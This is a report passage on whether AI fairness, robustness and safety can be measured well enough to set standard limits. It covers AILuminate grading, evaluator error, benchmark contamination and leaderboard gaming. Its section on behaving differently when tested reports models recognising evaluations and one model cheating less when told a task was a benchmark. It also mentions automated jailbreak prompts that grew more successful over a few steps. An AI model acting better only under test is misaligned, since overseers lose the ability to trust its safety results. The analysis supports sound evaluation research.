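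Other metrics have misleading scales. A metric might in theory run from 0, the fairest score, to 1, the least fair, even though no possible set of recommendations can score below 0.3 or above 0.6. A system that scores 0.5 looks middling but is two thirds of the way from the best possible score to the worst. Every system would fail if a standards committee set the limit at 0.25 and pass if it set the limit at 0.65.

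Rampisela and colleagues also found metrics that stay close to zero however unfair the recommendations are. Almost any system would pass a limit set on one of these. A metric that compares groups also can't replace one that compares individuals. If a job site gives excellent suggestions to half of its male users and half of its female users, and useless ones to everyone else, the gap between men and women is zero.

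The team fixed some of these faults by rewriting several formulas so that they always give a score, and so that 0 and 1 match the fairest and least fair results possible. The work covers one type of system, so it does not show how common such faults are elsewhere. Still, a standards body has good reason to test a metric on extreme cases before writing it into a standard, because this takes much less work than correcting the standard afterwards.

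### When there is no decision to count

Most of the measures above depend on a decision, such as whether to recommend an applicant or flag a defendant. A chatbot that gives career advice makes no such decision. Advice to become an engineer is a good outcome only for someone who would enjoy engineering, and no later event shows whether the advice was correct. Without correct answers, evaluators can't count false positives or false negatives, so Chouldechova's identity doesn't apply.

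To get outcomes they can count, testers might send a chatbot the same request many times, changing only the name, and record what it suggests. Suppose it suggests engineering in 60 of 100 answers to Mark and 45 of 100 answers to Maria. The ratio is 0.75, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the testers chose the names, the wording and the suggestion to count. If they had asked about jobs that involve helping people, the gap might have vanished or reversed. A standard that fixed one wording would make results comparable without making them representative. The standard would therefore need a large and varied set of requests, which somebody would have to choose.

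Testers can also have people or another model rate whole answers, but the result depends on what the raters score. If a model recommended medicine to Mark and nursing to Maria in equally warm and detailed answers, raters who scored only warmth and detail would find no difference.

If an employer uses the same chatbot to shortlist applicants, the impact ratio applies to the shortlisting decisions. If a hospital uses it to decide which patients need urgent care, error rates can be calculated once doctors have made a diagnosis. So one language model may need several fairness measures, depending on what its users do with it. A single fairness score for the model would average many situations, most of them irrelevant to any particular employer or hospital.

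### How much can be common

For tools that make yes-or-no decisions, a standard could require the counts behind the fairness measures instead of choosing between them. A developer would publish, for each group, how many people the tool correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared and wrongly cleared. Readers could then calculate the impact ratio, both error rates and the predictive value, with confidence intervals for each. A court and an employer could use the same report without agreeing on which figure matters. McCormack and Bendechache note that the EU AI Act already requires documentation for high-risk systems to cover accuracy for specific groups.

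Some of the counts will be missing, as they are for rejected job applicants. A court, for example, cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The standard could require the developer to report selection rates in every case and to list the counts it cannot obtain.

A common limit is harder to defend, though some versions remain mathematically possible, because the impossibility results are strictest about exact equality and a standard could allow some difference. If two groups had base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool had a false negative rate of 20% in both, predictive values of 85% and 75% would give false positive rates of 14% and 7%. No gap would exceed 10 percentage points. If the standard allowed only 5 points, predictive values of 82.5% and 77.5% would meet it, but the false positive rates would then be 17% and 6%. Getting every gap down to about 5 points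 would take a more accurate tool, with predictive values of about 91% and 86%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that the smaller the permitted gaps, the closer a tool must come to perfect prediction or the groups to equal base rates. The same tolerance would therefore be easy to meet in one field and unachievable in another.

A developer might also have to set a different cut-off for each group to stay within the tolerance. The Office of Legal Counsel would regard doing this by race as intentional discrimination, so meeting a limit may be illegal even when it is mathematically achievable.

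The identity can show the consequences of each choice. In the table of 1,000 people per group, lowering group A's false positive rate from 20% to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80% would spare 75 people a wrong flag and leave 300 more future offenders unflagged. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on what a flag does to a person and how serious the crimes are.

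## Can robustness and safety be measured well enough to fix a value?

Fairness measures for yes-or-no decisions are based on things an auditor can count, such as the people a tool wrongly flags. Robustness and safety also concern situations that haven't arisen yet, such as an unusual input or a user who wants help with a crime. Testers must choose which of these situations to try, and their choice can change the score greatly.

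### Accuracy under bounded changes

The most exact robustness metric comes from image recognition. Testers ask whether any small change to an image would make the model classify it wrongly. They first set a bound on the change, usually written ε (epsilon). The bound might be that no brightness value in the image may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Then:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change no larger than ε

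A larger bound can only lower this figure, because the model has more changes to withstand. The same model might score 90% with no changes, 70% at a bound of 4 and 45% at a bound of 8, so a score without its bound is incomplete. The right kind of bound also depends on the use. A railway worried about mud on its cameras needs to test changes that hide a few pixels completely, and a bound that allows only small shifts in brightness does not cover those.

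Testers can't try every permitted change. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, and if each can move up to 8 steps either way, the number of possible versions has more than 3,700 digits. Testers therefore use software to search for a change that causes an error. If the search finds one, the model has failed on that image. If it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, so the true score could be lower than the reported one but not higher.

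Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unchanged images correctly. A quick search finds changes that make it misclassify 300 of those 900, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A stronger search finds such changes for 450, which lowers the figure to 45%. Other software can sometimes prove that no permitted change would cause an error. If it proves this for 350 images, the true value lies between 35% and 45%. If the required minimum were 50%, the model would pass the quick test and fail the stronger one.

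In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automatic searches, on more than 50 published models. All but one did worse than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to adjust, which removes one source of flattering results. The findings are good evidence for a common test method, but they also show the danger of fixing a value too early. A committee that had based a limit on the published scores would have relied on figures that were nearly all too high.

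The international standards on this subject, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, deal with methods. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and most image recognition. Part 2, from 2023, covers how to choose and use formal methods, which are proofs like the one that gave the 35% above. The user still has to decide how large a change the network should withstand and what share of inputs must pass. Proofs of this kind are very hard to produce for large models, so people who test chatbots mostly rely on searches.

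### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

For language models, even the bound is hard to define, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Much of the testing therefore measures instead how well a chatbot's safeguards hold up against a user who tries to get round them. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, has a draft test that measures how much less safe a system is under attack than under ordinary prompts. So far it covers mainly models with open weights, and MLCommons doesn't name them in the results.

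These scores also depend on the strength of the test. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which software improved its prompts step by step against a particular model, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked against one system often worked less well against another, so one system could look more robust than another merely because a fixed list of prompts happened to work less well against it.

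Standards bodies are still at an early stage with this kind of testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a November draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes common terms for attacks and defences that later standards could use. The European standard on robustness is also unfinished. Evaluation guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

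A regulator could still use a robustness limit if it fixed the bound and named the version of the test. Failing would be solid evidence against a system, but passing would show only that this test had not found enough errors to fail the system. The regulator would have to repeat the assessment whenever someone published a better way to search for errors.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is one of the most developed attempts to give chatbots a common safety score. Version 1.0 tests for 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and five are non-physical, including defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on the setting, and an organisation can leave them out where they don't apply. A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category.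 For example, a chatbot may explain what a nerve agent is but may not help someone make one.

Contractors wrote 24,000 English prompts, 2,000 for each category. Half form a practice set. MLCommons has published a tenth of that set and gives developers the rest on request. The other half form the official test, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some ask directly for harmful help, and others know a little about AI safeguards. None imitates an expert attacker, who Ghosh and colleagues say would get substantially more unsafe answers.

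The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. Several AI models then judge whether each answer violates the standard. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that human raters had labelled, with the label decided by a majority vote of three raters. It keeps the models and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise build the same judge into its product as a filter and get a perfect score even though the product wasn't perfectly safe.

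The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. MLCommons divides this by a reference score, and the resulting ratio determines every grade except the highest. To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Requirement | Kind of limit |
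|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers violate the standard | Absolute |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate | Relative |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | Relative |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's rate | Relative |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | Relative |

Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its answers and a company's chatbot does so in 2.8%. The ratio is 1.4, so the chatbot is graded Good. Then better small models appear, and the reference rate falls to 1%. The chatbot's ratio is now 2.8 and its grade drops to Fair, although its answers have not changed.

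MLCommons wants the grades to become harder to earn as the technology improves. Its method also guarantees that at least two widely available models earn Good or better, so the grade is always achievable. The reference system, though, serves as both a measurement reference and the basis for an acceptance limit. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes Good as a "competitive level of safety" given the state of the art. But a school that wants a chatbot for ten-year-olds needs to know whether the best small open models are safe enough for children.

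A different weakness of the absolute grade is that it counts all violations equally. A chatbot that gave violating answers to 12 of the 12,000 official prompts would score exactly 0.1% and be graded Excellent overall, even if all 12 answers helped users make weapons. Its violation rate in that category would then be 1.2%. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, so a buyer could find this out, but not from the overall grade alone.

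### Sampling and evaluator error

The 12,000 prompts are a sample of everything that people might ask. If a chatbot violates the standard in 1% of its answers, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 12,000) = 0.0018, or about 0.2 percentage points

Each category has only 1,000 prompts, so the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. A measured rate of 1% in one category is therefore compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. If the reference system gives 10 violating answers in a category and a chatbot gives 16, the chatbot's grade is Fair, but two equally safe systems would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

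The real margins may be wider because some of the prompts are related. MLCommons let its contractors write several variants of one original prompt. If the 12,000 prompts came in groups of ten, and a chatbot always responded alike within a group, they would give only as much information as 1,200 separate prompts, and the overall margin would also be almost 0.6 points. NIST has published a statistical method that deals with part of this problem and demonstrated it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is and what NIST calls generalized accuracy, which is accuracy beyond the particular questions in the benchmark.

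More prompts would not correct mistakes by the AI models that judge the answers. Ghosh and colleagues believe these mistakes are the largest source of error. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe answers. The table uses illustrative rates to show what would happen with an evaluator that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers.

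| True violation rate | Violations caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 3.8% |

A system with a true rate of 1% unsafe answers gets a reported rate of 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe. A perfectly safe system would get a reported rate of 1%, ten times the maximum for Excellent.

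Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference system's score is too high for the same reason, which makes the ratio more trustworthy than either score. But wrong flags add about the same amount to both scores, so they make systems look more alike than they are. If the reference's true rate is 2% and a chatbot's is 3.2%, the true ratio is 1.6 and the chatbot should be graded Fair, but the reported rates give a ratio of about 1.4, which is graded Good. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the error band around one result can span several grades.

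Someone who knew the evaluator's error rates could correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − share of safe answers flagged) ÷ (share of violations caught − share of safe answers flagged)

With the figures above, a reported rate of 1.89% corrects to a true rate of 1%. But if the evaluator flagged 1.5% of safe answers instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be only 0.4%. At such low rates, a small error in the evaluator's assumed error rate changes the result a lot.

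It would be simpler to have people check every answer that the evaluator flags. At a reported rate of 1.9%, about 230 of the 12,000 answers would need checking, which a small team could do in a few days. This would remove most of the wrong flags but would not find missed violations. A standard with a limit close to zero should require this check, while one with a looser limit could rely on the automatic evaluator alone. If the limit were 5%, a system with a true rate of 1% would clearly pass and one with a true rate of 8% would clearly fail, even if the rate of wrong flags were uncertain by half a percentage point.

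### Whether the scores measure safety

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. About half of the definitions of what a benchmark was meant to measure were contested, a particular problem for ideas such as harmlessness. A committee that adopts a safety benchmark with a contested definition also adopts one side's view of what safety is.

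*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. It combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could improve its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

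A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may give safer medical advice because it knows more medicine. But the safety score then adds little to what a buyer could learn from a capability test. Researchers also disagree on how to classify TruthfulQA. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists it under general capabilities.

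Weak models can also look safer than they are. In a pilot study, MLCommons gave models images and questions that were dangerous only in combination, such as a bottle of bleach with "Should I drink this?" Some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version might understand the question and give a harmful answer, which would lower its safety score.

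A metric can measure something very different from what its name suggests. Under AILuminate's rule on specialised advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, raters check whether an answer contains a disclaimer, not whether it is true. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election passes if it adds that the information may be inaccurate, while one that gives the right date without a disclaimer fails. Checking for disclaimers is easier, because raters don't have to look up election law in every state. But a voter would learn almost nothing from a good grade in this category about whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

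MLCommons says its chatbot safety tests have only "negative predictive power", which means that they can reveal weaknesses but a good grade doesn't prove that a chatbot has none.

### The product or the developer interface

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how AI products answer questions about voting. In October its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in a sample from that month were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

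Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive. A developer interface, or API, lets other companies' software send prompts directly to a model, and it may lack the instructions and filters that a company adds to its own app. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from Claude's website. NPR reported the dispute in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

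Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice between the API and the ordinary chat page can matter. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompts both ways to seven chatbot systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks and ran each prompt five times. They sent the two requests in each pair within seconds of each other so that an update couldn't explain the difference. They also turned off chat history and, where possible, web search.

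On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the chat page, and repeated answers agreed more often. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The team gave the API publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions and varied its settings, but this didn't reliably remove the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers on the chat page, so the team may sometimes have compared slightly different models.

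If a standard required 90% accuracy, a chatbot that scored 92% through the API and 88.6% on the chat page would pass one test and fail the other.

These results don't settle the argument about Claude. The average gap is far too small to explain an error rate of one in three, and the API did better, not worse as Anthropic suggested. But Wang and colleagues did not test election answers, and a safeguard that directs voters to an official website could affect those much more than answers to mathematics problems. The best evidence would be the full results of the nonprofit's comparison, with the same questions asked on the website and through the API on the same day.

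A separate test raises the same doubt. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) examined answers about voting in ten states in June, with web search turned on. They queried five of the six chatbots through APIs, which they warned may lack the election safeguards in the consumer products. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. But the two teams counted different things. De la Fuente and colleagues also recorded incomplete or unclear answers, which raise their rate to 29% if counted as failures. They considered all of the 12% potentially misleading to voters, whereas the nonprofit put only 5.9% of its answers in that category.

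A standard therefore has to specify which system to test. Testers should test a public app through the app itself, with its filters on. A company that builds its own product on the API needs results for the API, and then for its finished product. For this reason, MLCommons lists bare models separately from complete systems, and it doesn't let a company advertise a grade for a system whose instructions or filters differ from those of the tested system. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so even a grade for the right system may go out of date.

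### NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations

The US government is working on common methods for tests like these. The main document is AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The current version appears to be the initial public draft, which NIST released on January 30, 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31 and divided the practices into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

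The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff in organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but considers them useful for organisations short of time, money or expertise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the agency findings on the reliability of AI agents that the researchers considered directly relevant. An agent that completes a task one day and fails at it the next can have a respectable average score and still be unfit for work where every failure is expensive.

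NIST has also moved towards tests that organisations design for themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that would help each organisation build its own evaluation instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". On November 24, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in its drafts in place of "AI". Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model, which Anthropic tried to measure in its trials on biological weapons.

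These documents could remove some of the differences between the two election tests, such as what each team counted as a failure. They are much less likely to produce an acceptance limit. The NAAIMES guidance, which refers readers to AI 800-2 for testing AI agents, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. An election office that followed such guidance could learn that a chatbot gets 12% of its voting answers wrong, but would still have to decide for itself whether to put the chatbot on its website.

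## Do standard metrics get gamed or turn into checklists?

If an election office refuses any chatbot that gets more than 5% of voting answers wrong, developers have a reason to get the error rate down to 5%. They might improve the answers, but they might also test 20 versions and report only the best score, even if it was luck, train the chatbot on the test questions, or sell one that answers more carefully when it detects a test. If the rule is vague about which products it covers, a developer may be able to satisfy it without changing anything.

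Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The law doesn't explain how this happens, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A remedy for lucky scores, for example, does nothing about a chatbot that detects when it is being tested.

### Reporting the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has several versions of a chatbot, and each would answer exactly 80% of all possible questions correctly. A 400-question test measures this with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or two percentage points, so a version can easily score 78% or 82% by chance. The developer tests every version and publishes only the highest score. The acceptance limit is 83%. If the chance errors in the versions' scores are independent, the results are as follows.

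| Versions tested | Average best score | Chance that the best score reaches 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 2 | 81% | 14% |
| 10 | 83% | 53% |
| 27 | 84% | 87% |

No version is good enough, but a developer who tests 27 of them will probably have a passing score to publish. The top-scoring version would average 80% if it were retested on new questions. A longer test would also help, because with 40,000 questions the best of 27 versions would average only about 80.4%.

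Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. It did not announce this as a policy. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found the private versions by sampling the site's contests between January and March. Google had 10 in the same period, and academic laboratories had none.

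To test how much a second attempt could help, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the site's scale, a gap that size means winning about 52% of contests instead of 50%. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

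The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better of two versions is ordinary product development. But the chosen version's published score will tend to be too high, and a rival that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

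Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as the paper discloses. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained.

### Training towards the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the Chatbot Arena ranking, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Companies have unequal access to this data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with open weights shared about 30%.

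Training can spoil a test even if nobody intends it to. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests that the model isn't shown. Companies soon began quoting their scores when they launched new models. But the projects and their bug fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the fixes before it takes the test.

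OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini returned the correct fix with its line numbers.

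Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because a function didn't have the name the original programmer had chosen, which the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features the report hadn't requested.

The two faults together are worse than either alone. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it's still about 82 of the 500 problems. If a model can pass those only by having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most about 84%. A buyer who required 85% would then have accepted only models that had memorised answers. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

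Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the coding benchmark of that name "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less affected by models having seen the tasks in training. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. A standard that had named either benchmark would have needed correcting within two years.

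### Behaving differently when tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The metric, test method and limit were all precise, and more precision would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road.

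AI models can recognise tests too. In 2025 and 2026, developers acknowledged this in several system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Researchers may find signs of recognition in a model's reasoning, such as a remark that the situation looks artificial, or in its internal workings. Developers generally treat this as a reason to be less confident in their safety results.

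*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the safety scores for this effect or easily judge how much less confident to be in them.

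A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, was tempted to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If a standard allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass when told it was being tested and fail when not told. The comparison used only one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

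Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software deliberately, so prosecutors could show that the company meant to deceive. An AI model might behave better in tests without its developer intending it or knowing about it. A ban on cheating software would not cover that case.

### Following the letter of New York's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, was meant to help applicants avoid biased tools and to encourage employers to buy fairer ones. Employers can comply without achieving either aim. They must publish impact ratios, but they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe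 their hiring.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

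The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because an employer might use no such tool or might send its notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

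Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers may be reporting only their best scores, as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

The law gives employers with a low ratio a reason not to publish it. If they stay silent, they risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but if they publish, a rejected applicant could use the figure in court. Publishing has become less risky since the study because the federal government has pulled back from disparate-impact cases, though applicants can still sue.

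The city has done little to find missing or faulty audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

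Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore couldn't detect an employer that had published nothing. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would benefit their employer.

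Even a proper audit can miss the bias it is supposed to find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing the Audits* examined all 116 audits its researchers could find up to November 2024 and judged them incomplete evaluations of bias, although employers and vendors had suggested otherwise.

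The median-based metric for tools that score applicants is particularly weak. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if men have 18 of the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, examined a range of theoretical cases and concluded that the metric can't reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which carries out bias audits.

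At the Barcelona employment agency, women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to these totals, like those in New York, would have cleared the system. Her audit of the whole process found that women were much less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time jobs, with a ratio of 0.758, and that there were salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

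Adding an acceptance limit of 0.8 to the New York law would not have solved these problems. Nearly all the published ratios are already above 0.8, and an employer with a low ratio would have even more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to its tool. A clearer definition of who must report would do more, as would a central register, which the city doesn't have.

### What a management certificate shows

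A company can also get a certificate for responsible AI without reaching any particular test score. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct faults. An outside certifier interviews staff and checks a sample of the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. It covers only the activities listed in its scope, which may not include the product a customer wants to buy.

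The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one vendor of hiring tools investigates any impact ratio below 0.9, while another ignores everything above 0.6. Both follow their criteria and keep good records, so both could be certified. A customer learns from the certificate that each vendor has a routine for dealing with problems, but not what the vendor found or chose to tolerate.

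Such a routine is still worth having, because a score from March doesn't show whether anyone will repeat the test after an update in June, or whether a complaint will reach someone who can fix the fault. A clinic that relies on its chatbot's vendor to report every update would want to know that the vendor has a procedure for this. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers run such a quality system and also test the product, linking each danger the providers identify to the measures that control it and the tests that check those measures.

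A quality-management certificate turns into a checklist when buyers or regulators accept it in place of product tests. Europe runs some risk of this while its quality-management standard is the only standard with legal effect, because providers can show that they have good procedures more easily than they can show that they have a good product.

### Whether private tests are any better

A developer that picks its own test hardly needs to game it, so the failures of public tests don't show that standardisation is worse than letting developers choose. A developer could run ten benchmarks and publish the most flattering result, which improves its chances in the same way as testing ten versions of a chatbot. It could also choose how to group the data after seeing the results. Such choices can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. The pymetrics researchers pooled their data, which is an ordinary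 method, but this hid the differences between positions.

Common tests also made it possible to discover most of these problems. Singh and colleagues could compare the treatment of 243 models because all of them appeared in one ranking. OpenAI could look for memorised answers in its rivals' models because the whole industry used the same 500 problems. State auditors could check the city's work because the law had made employers publish.

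A faulty standard test can mislead more people than a faulty private one, which misleads only one company's customers. SWE-bench Verified misled everybody who relied on it. Developers also have more to gain from training towards a test that every buyer reads. A pass mark adds to this incentive because a developer just below it needs only a tiny improvement to pass. *Null Compliance* cites research from several fields which found that measurements become less reliable close to the value that decides the outcome.

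These cases support using common test methods rather than private ones, but they give much less support to using one published score to decide whether a product may be sold.

### Remedies and their costs

Recording every attempt is the easiest way to guard against lucky scores. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the result of every version a company submits, without letting the company withdraw any. They also want it to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Companies might respond by testing less, which would be a problem if early tests reveal faults. A standard could avoid this by allowing unlimited practice on one set of questions and counting every attempt on another.

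In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for an "audit trail" behind every ranking, with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of problems. Such a trail could have warned buyers earlier about faults in SWE-bench Verified, but only if someone had done the checks. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release, and many faults still got through.

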